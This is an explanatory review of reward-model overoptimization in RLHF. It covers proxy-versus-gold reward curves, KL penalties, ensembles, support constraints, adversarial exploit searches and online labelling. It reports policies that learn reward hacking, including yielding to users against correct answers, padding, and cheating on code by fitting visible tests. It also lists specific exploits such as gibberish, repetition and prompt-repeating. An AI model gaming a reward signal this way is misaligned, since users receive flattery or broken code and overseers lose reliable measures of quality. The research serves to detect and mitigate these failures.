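An auditor can automate the search for features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers, which sort text into categories. A language model reads batches of examples with the labels hidden and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method runs every program on the data, keeps those associated with a label, and checks that the association holds in a separate part of the data. It then edits the pattern out of some examples to see whether the classifier's answer changes.

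They also ran the search, without the editing step, on the responses in RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, where the right response is usually a refusal, apologetic refusals were the strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 161. In the questions about staying on topic, long, heavily formatted responses tended to be wrong. In mathematics, the right answers tended to open the way a teacher would. The questions about following precise instructions were the only ones where the search found nothing, after 95 candidate patterns.

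These are faults in the benchmark more than in any reward model, but they affect how its scores should be interpreted. A reward model that just scored apologies highly could do well on the safety questions, although the same tendency apparently ruined Huang and colleagues' training run. But a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's main experiments, on whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10, yet neither of the two classifiers they tested used it.

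*RewardExplainer* tests the reward model by checking whether edits change its scores. It adds each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then uses the results to train the language model that proposes the behaviours. Even after this training, both edits worked for only about 45% of the language model's proposals on one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, compared with 38% of GPT-4o's.

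From 50 pairs, the method found six likely biases in RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back, straying into related topics, sounding decisive, and adding precise statements of uncertainty. The last is surprising because Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize admissions of uncertainty. Apparently "80–90% confidence" sounds more expert than "I'm not entirely sure." A standard audit checklist would have included length, but probably not precise statements of uncertainty.

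Like *RewardExplainer*, Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* can find only patterns that appear in the responses it analyzes. The rule "one token makes up more than half of the response" would be easy to program and would catch the "Javascript" output. But *UNMASK* drops any pattern that appears in too few examples, and this one almost certainly appears in none of RewardBench 2's responses.

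## How far can a policy be trained before the score stops tracking quality?

Quality usually improves with the score early in training. How long this lasts depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimization method. Developers can stop training early, penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point, combine several reward models, or keep the policy's outputs similar to the reward model's training data. Each of these methods can limit the effect of some undiscovered errors in the reward model, but none protects against all of them.

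### The gold-reward experiment

To find the turning point, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They took 100,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy and labelled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimized policies against each proxy.

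They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The gold reward R then followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is how fast quality rises at first and b is how quickly the benefit declines. With best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 5 nats (the best of about 400 responses), the whole gain would be gone at 20 nats (the best of more than a billion responses). With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, and a training run can easily go that far.

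Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to N = 60,000. They also found that b shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. Training the proxy on more comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000, because proxies trained on fewer hardly beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help.

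The safe KL divergence from the initial policy differs between reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version of the experiment that used human choices. The researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer raised the other model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this result understates the problem, because both reward models had the same pretraining data and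 probably shared some errors.

Quality can still decline with further training when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

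### Decline among ordinary answers

Random noise in the scores can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Among responses that score s points above average, the expected improvement in quality is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When quality and error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better on average. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Quality falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimization moves responses outside the range the proxy was trained on.

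That range can run out while the text still looks normal. Best-of-N returns only responses that the starting policy actually wrote, and the proxies had learned from pairs of that same policy's responses. One of the paper's examples asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy, a small one with 12 million parameters, made these choices:

| N | Answer chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
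|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer at N = 10 but switched to the tornado answer at a larger N. None of these answers is gibberish, and the later ones are grammatical and sound confident. The gold reward model also made a mistake by rating the pothole above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

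*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found the same kind of decline on grade-school mathematics, where an answer key replaces the gold reward. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected the one a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. In one of their examples, the answer ranked first out of 1,000 works through a laundry problem in numbered steps but halves David's load instead of Sarah's. For another problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

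Part of overoptimization is the reward model selecting badly among plausible answers. The best-of-N test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend can measure this part before training. A random sample of the reference policy's responses would contain few of the high-scoring ones that best-of-N selects.

### How much quality the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference policy, the best attainable improvement in quality grows roughly as

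√(min(log M, K))

They derived it from a deliberately simple model. There is a large collection of possible responses, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the qualities or the prompt. A policy then sees the results and the prompt and picks a relevant response. However cleverly it uses the comparisons, its average improvement over μ is at most

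σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K in this bound comes from the limit on drift. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of one that ignores quality can gain at most σ√(2K) in average quality. Choosing the best of N independent draws comes close to this limit, where K is about log N.

The other half of the bound depends on responses that appear in no comparison. Because qualities are independent, the comparisons carry no information about such a response, and its expected quality is still μ. Choosing it gains nothing on average, whatever score the proxy gives it, so all the improvement must come from compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of that many draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

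Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to the bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses takes at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. A policy that chooses the highest-ranked relevant response then achieves the same rate of growth as the bound. Noisy labels change the constants but not the rate.

K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one allows drift that is not guided by the data. More data helps little. If every response were relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the upper bound only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

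To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any N.

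For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, they fitted four curves to the results of ten training runs:

| Improvement assumed to grow with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The √(log M) curve accounted for between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation (R²) across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. This is good evidence that quality grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root, because log M and its square root rise almost in proportion between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Log M fitted slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels, although the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin with the larger proxies and noiseless labels.

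Assuming independent qualities is a drastic simplification, since a real reward model learns about new responses from the features they share with old ones. Taken literally, the theory would allow no improvement in this experiment, because nobody had compared any responses to the 128 new test prompts. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. They also found that the gold scores for the four prompts they checked did not follow bell curves exactly, so the formula works better than expected from its assumptions.

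The theory also underestimates the harm from unseen exploits. It assumes that an uncompared response with an inflated score is of average quality, so a policy trained toward such scores ends up no worse than it began. But optimized gibberish is far worse than average. Every response in the experiment came from the reference policy, so the results cover only selection among ordinary answers, not training a policy that could write stranger ones.

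### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is attractive against errors that nobody has seen because it requires no knowledge of the exploits. But it penalizes useful changes as well as harmful ones. Gao and colleagues found that quality in their runs depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

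Kwa and colleagues' proof that a penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed uses a policy that behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time. Take all responses that score above some high threshold t, and raise their total probability to 10/t. Whatever t is, they then add at least 10 points to the average score. The KL divergence depends on how rare those responses were to begin with:

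| Threshold t | New probability | KL divergence if the original probability was 1/t³ | KL divergence if it was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case (1/t³), the penalty falls towards zero as t rises, so no penalty coefficient is large enough to offset the gain in reward. The policy earns a much higher average reward because one response in 100,000 has an extremely high score. Its other responses are unchanged, so its average quality is about the same as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They don't claim that training would necessarily produce such a policy, since other policies also earn high rewards.

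Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. This can fail when the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, scores are right on average at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have noisy scores. The very highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre responses that were overrated by chance, so past a certain point, selecting harder for high scores no longer finds better responses.

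Kwa and colleagues conclude that current reward models are probably light-tailed. Starling's scores for ordinary responses were bell-shaped, and a smaller reward model built on Pythia 1.4B gave roughly bell-shaped scores to random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. One plot had an outlier that a heavy tail could have produced, but another test was consistent with a light tail.

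They then had to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, since light tails and independent errors should have prevented it. Their best guess is that errors aren't independent of quality, because features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also tend to make a response worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the public ones.

A penalty can still keep a policy away from very strange text. The optimized gibberish described earlier, which was 2,048 tokens long, scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. At β = 0.1, that lead can offset the penalty on 260 nats of improbability, or about 0.13 nats per token, and few gibberish strings are that predictable. At β = 0.01, the limit rises to 1.3 nats per token, which a highly repetitive string might meet. These figures assume that the developer uses the raw scores, and they ignore equally good variants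 of the string.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust a high score when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_k:

mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case: min(r₁, …, r_k)

variance penalty: r̄ − λ · Var(r₁, …, r_k)

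Take five reward models and three invented responses, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Exploit of one model | 9, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Exploit of all five | 9, 8, 9, 8, 9 | 8.6 | 8 | 8.5 |

When the models' scores are averaged, one model that badly overrates an exploit is enough to rank it above the good answer. The other two rules rank that exploit below the good answer, even if nobody knows what the exploit is. All three rules rank the exploit that every model overrates above the good answer.

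Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and small proxies. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, quality did not decline under the worst-case and variance rules, but the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final best-of-N result, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

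Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which made the policy clearly worse. The ensemble takes fairly little compute to train because its members are copies of one pretrained model that differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

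Starting every reward model from the same pretrained model saves compute, but it is also the main weakness of this approach. In the earlier example of repeated tokens, the weight on repetition kept its initial value. If five reward models started with independent random weights, the chance that all five would reward repetition would be only 1 in 32, so the worst-case rule would usually catch the exploit. But copies of one pretrained model compute similar internal features from the text, so they are likely to extrapolate in the same direction.

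Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Summaries chosen by a single reward model using best-of-64 sampling won 85.3% of comparisons against the starting policy on average. The win rate rose to 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained one. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles. They found more overoptimization when they used a different judge, which had not been trained on the same preference data, than when they used their main evaluator.

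Even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, they shared some errors, so the ensemble rewarded the same flaws they did. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed their numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

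Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls, which makes the ensemble a good guide to uncertainty there. Far from the training data, however, they may all continue the same trend and agree confidently on a wrong answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point by proving that, as an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the one that is optimal for their average score, which still includes any bias they share.

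### Staying close to the data

Another approach is to penalize unfamiliar responses. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. The network predicts less accurately on unusual responses, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. The method needs no examples of exploits. On grade-school mathematics, it raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%, and the flawed laundry answer dropped from 1st place to 996th.

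A response can be unfamiliar without being wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems outside mathematics, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty added. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%. Here the penalty helped mostly by outweighing a bad reward model. Making the predictor more accurate tended to hurt performance, apparently because it then predicted unusual responses too well to flag them. Yu and colleagues tested only selection among samples, so a policy trained against the combined score might still produce text that scores well on both parts.

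The strongest result for reinforcement learning is in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its own training responses. A token is unsupported if that output gives it zero probability at that point. During PPO, unsupported tokens get the lowest possible value, and the values of supported tokens don't change. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point, as long as it uses text like the reward model's training responses.

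The proxy was less reliable on unsupported responses. When responses from training were paired with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts, the proxy agreed with the gold reward model about which was better in 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimization set in.

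With the support constraint, the proxy and gold rewards both kept rising for proxies of three sizes, and the final gold reward was the highest of any method tested. Most of the alternatives, including KL penalties and ensembles of four reward models, still led to overoptimization. The constraint also worked at KL distances where a KL penalty had already failed. But the gold reward again came from a model, and the policy, Alpaca-7B, was already old at the time.

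Of the limits tested so far, this one most directly targets extrapolation error, and it should exclude most gibberish, including kinds no one has seen before. Repetition is harder to exclude. The first few repeats of "Javascript" would probably count as unsupported, but a language model soon assigns a high probability to the next one. The constraint would also do little about apologies, flattery or goblins, which use ordinary words in ordinary contexts. Dai and colleagues say that their method assumes the reward model is accurate on supported text, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported responses.

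## Does training the reward model on discovered exploits close the gap?

Limits on training leave the reward model's errors in place. Developers can try to remove the errors by searching for bad responses that score high and retraining the reward model to score them low. This works against the exploits that the search finds, and sometimes against similar ones, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no exploits remain. Developers can also keep collecting labels on the policy's current responses, but this usually costs more and can only correct errors that the labellers notice.

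### A search for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search with a method called Adv-RM. It needs two reward models, the target and a second one for comparison. Reinforcement learning trains a language model, the attacker, to write responses that score high with the target and low with the second model. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, on a common scale, the attacker's reward is

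r₁ − λ·r₂, provided that r₁ > T(x)

where T(x) is the average target score of the starting policy's responses to the prompt. A response that scores below T(x) earns a lower reward than any response above it. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12. At λ = 10, a good answer that scores 1 with both models earns −9, while nonsense that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model earns 31.

The heavy weight on the second model matters because two reward models can both rate a response highly and disagree only about how good it is. In a simulated setting with a gold reward model, the attack worked on 93% of training prompts by a strict standard. With equal weights it worked on 16%, and without the threshold T(x) it never worked.

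The researchers then attacked three leading reward models of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the target gave the attacker's response a higher score than another response that the judges preferred. By human judgement, the attacks had a success rate of 100% against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and 83% and 79% against two Nemotron models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, one Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the other to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

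For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times the length that gave the best results. Those policies exploited the same reward models only 18% to 24% of the time. In the simulated setting, their responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So the attacker found exploits that this longer ordinary training mostly did not reach.

### When disagreement is a warning

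Adv-RM has no human labels for the attacker's responses, so it treats strong disagreement between the two reward models as a sign that a response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in the simulated setting. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.70 among the attacker's responses, but almost zero (−0.05) among the starting policy's ordinary responses.

The two reward models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so they disagreed little on ordinary responses, and mostly for reasons unrelated to quality. The attacker produced much larger disagreements. Part of the stronger correlation arises because the attacker searched for text that the second model scored very low, and that model is usually right about very bad text.

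Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding exploits, but that subtracting it from the reward throughout training may mostly add noise. That is a reasonable reading of the −0.05, although such a penalty helped somewhat in the ensemble experiments described earlier.

### Two rounds of retraining

To repair the reward model, the researchers turned each exploit into a training pair, with the attacker's response as the rejected one and an above-average-scoring response from the starting policy as the preferred one. An exploit qualified if it scored above T(x) and caused more disagreement than about 97.5% of ordinary responses would if disagreement followed a bell curve. The researchers added around 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded.

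They then trained policies against the repaired reward model. According to judge models, the policies stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated setting, peak quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality held up for longer, which helps a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

The repaired model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, and the ordinary model scored 83.3, so a developer comparing only these scores would have had almost no reason to prefer the repaired model.

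The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, including 384 to train the two attackers, compared with 224 for ordinary training. It required no new human labels. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the exploits. They also tested a method that uses less compute and adds responses to other prompts as extra comparisons. It also did well, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

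### What a failed search rules out

When the attack stops working, the developer learns that this attacker, starting from this language model and using this second reward model, no longer finds exploits. If it failed on all 128 held-out prompts, she could say with 95% confidence, by the earlier rule of 3/n, that it succeeds on fewer than about 2.3% of such prompts. This bound would not apply to an attacker that searches differently.

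Other exploits can remain after training on the discovered ones. In the earlier example, if a search finds repeated tokens and the developer adds responses containing them as rejected examples, training makes the weight on repetition negative. But if none of the pairs contain stray code fragments, the weight on code fragments is still arbitrary. Training a new reward model from scratch gives that weight a new random value, so code fragments that were harmless before the repair could become an exploit after it.

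Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response that both reward models overrate. Its attacker also writes ordinary language-model text, so it doesn't search the scrambled text where *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* later found enormous scores. Nobody seems to have run that later search on a reward model repaired with Adv-RM, so it is unknown whether the repair would hold against it. Training on the scrambled examples is also still a proposal.

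Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM against exploits that consist of readable text. They measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its summaries were, and how often it cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the visible tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

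| Training | Gave in to the user | Summary length (tokens) | Cheated on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on their own attacker's examples | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model plus a detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

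Adv-RM prevented much of the damage, but the policy still cheated on more than a third of programming tasks. Beigi and colleagues think this is because both of Adv-RM's reward models learned the same biases from the same data, so their scores don't diverge on these exploits.

The detector in the last row is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates whether a response is genuine. The researchers trained it against an attacker that tried to evade it, then used it to cut the reward of suspicious responses. Because they freeze the detector before they train the policy, it differs less from a retrained reward model than their description suggests. They call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and the detector continuous protection. They argue that the detector should hold up because it has already faced an attacker that tried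 harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would.

Repairs seem to generalize to similar exploits and much less to dissimilar ones. In their results, a detector trained on examples of giving in to users cut summary length from 347 to 178 tokens, nearly as much as one trained on length. But it reduced cheating on code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while a detector trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Similarly, the LLM judges that learned to reject a lone colon had been trained on truncated answers, a closely related failure.

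None of this tests degenerate output, the kind a fixed audit is least likely to contain. Beigi and colleagues gave their attacker a KL penalty partly to keep it from writing degenerate text that would earn a high reward too easily, which makes sense for a study of subtle exploits.

### Labelling what the policy writes now

A developer can also search for exploits by collecting new comparisons of the policy's responses as the policy changes. The 2017 Atari experiments normally worked this way, and language-model developers also adopted the practice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Bai, Jones and colleagues as evidence that periodic updates give better results than a single round of data collection.

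Suppose a fraction p of the policy's responses contain an exploit, and labellers compare random pairs of its responses. A pair shows whether people dislike the exploit only if exactly one of its two responses contains it, which happens with probability

2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.1%, about 2 pairs in 1,000 compare a response that contains the exploit with one that doesn't. If training raises p to 50%, the figure is 500, and the reward model gets plenty of corrections. But at p = 99% it falls to about 20, and once every response contains the exploit, there are no such pairs. So new comparisons help most if the reward model gets them before nearly every response contains the exploit, or if some pairs include older responses. Adv-RM avoids the problem by always pairing an exploit with an ordinary response.

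Asghari and colleagues compared several schedules for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. One collected all the comparisons from the starting policy. Another trained a new reward model and a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons. Shorter intervals improve results but require training from scratch more often, so a third method updated both models slightly after every 64 comparisons. The best method also chose which pairs to label, drawing 16 responses to each prompt and picking the pair on which 100 small scoring networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it performed as well as the first method did with 200,000.

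That is a large reduction, but collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 still means stopping for labels more than 300 times. In the experiment, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for people and supplied the labels instantly. The same model also judged the final policies, so if a policy had learned to exploit one of the model's errors, the results would have counted that as an improvement.

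New labels alone did not keep training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then got much worse. They prevented the decline by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

### Why fresh comparisons can beat a larger fixed set

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain the advantage mathematically. They study policies of the form

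π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

where φ lists a response's features and θ their weights. The aim is to learn the weights θ* of the ideal policy from comparisons. How hard this is depends on coverage, a number C that is large when some feature varies much more in the ideal policy's responses than in the responses that people compare.

If all n pairs come from the starting policy, then in the worst case every method has an error in θ of at least roughly

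√(d·C / n)

where d is the number of features. More data helps, but the factor C never goes away. If the policy instead collects a new batch of n comparisons in each of K rounds, and n is large enough relative to C, its squared error is at most roughly

max(R² / n, R²·η^(2K))

Here R bounds the distance between the starting and ideal weights, and η is a number below 1. Each batch brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next covers the relevant features better and provides more information.

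Reaching an error of ε takes about C/ε² comparisons from the starting policy, or about C·ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, with new batches. These estimates leave out constants, which can be large. For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, they give a million comparisons from the starting policy and about 39,000 with new batches.

Even when developers collect new batches, the first batch still comes from the starting policy and has to be large relative to C. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of responses designed to vary every feature. In theory, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. A well-designed fixed set can therefore be valuable to auditors too, but its designer has to know the features in advance.

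If all the assumptions held, the policy would converge on the ideal one, so no exploit would survive for long. The hardest assumption to meet is that labels follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller makes systematic errors, the policy will converge on the labeller's preferences instead.

Their experiments support the theory on ordinary quality. On a summarization task, a policy trained on new comparisons kept improving over five rounds, while one that reused the first round's data levelled off and then declined. On general chat, three rounds of new comparisons gave a win rate of 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over fixed data. In both tasks the labels came from a reward model that never changed, so new comparisons could not have corrected that model's errors.

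### Updating the reward model without new labels

Because new labels are expensive, some researchers try to update the reward model without them. Huang and colleagues, who described the policy that kept apologizing, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. An added layer extracts information from those states and combines it with the reward model's representation of the text. The information from the hidden states gets more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, the method trains only this layer and the final scoring layer, so it takes little extra computing.

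Ordinary quality improved. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, the win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 28.4% with a frozen reward model to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

The method's weakness is how it chooses training pairs. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. If apologies score highest, the update teaches the reward model to prefer them even more. The hidden states might change some scores enough to avoid this, but when they don't, no outside judgement corrects the reward model.

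Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a method with the same weakness. Their reward model learns to predict the average score for each prompt. The method then treats responses that score well above that average as positive examples and those well below it as negative ones. If the average is 5, an exploit that scores 15 becomes a positive example and an honest answer that scores 3 becomes a negative one. The method raised average accuracy on six fixed benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, but this provides little evidence about how it handles exploits. Wang and colleagues point out that new human labels or an outside judge would bring back the cost they set out to avoid. But when an exploit and an excellent answer both score high, telling them apart requires an outside judgement.

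### What labellers would still miss

People would catch most degenerate output. Anyone comparing a sensible answer with "Javascript" repeated two hundred times will choose the sensible answer, so even a few hundred human comparisons at the right moment should be very effective against this kind of collapse. A language model is a cheaper labeller but riskier, because the judge that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer would have labelled it correct in every new batch too.

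Flattery is harder to train out because people often like it. In trial comparisons, users preferred the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew, so more comparisons from the same users might well have increased the flattery. Labellers can also overcorrect a reward model or replace one bias with another, as happened with corrections for length.

Some responses are too hard to compare. Asghari and colleagues expect this to become more common as AI systems improve, and suggest that an AI system could help, for instance by explaining why one response is better so that a person can check the reasoning. This should help with long proofs or programs, though a persuasive explanation of the wrong choice could mislead the person checking it.

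Overuse of the word "goblin" would probably go unnoticed even if careful human labellers made new comparisons every day, because a labeller who compares two answers at a time doesn't see how often the word appears in the model's other answers.
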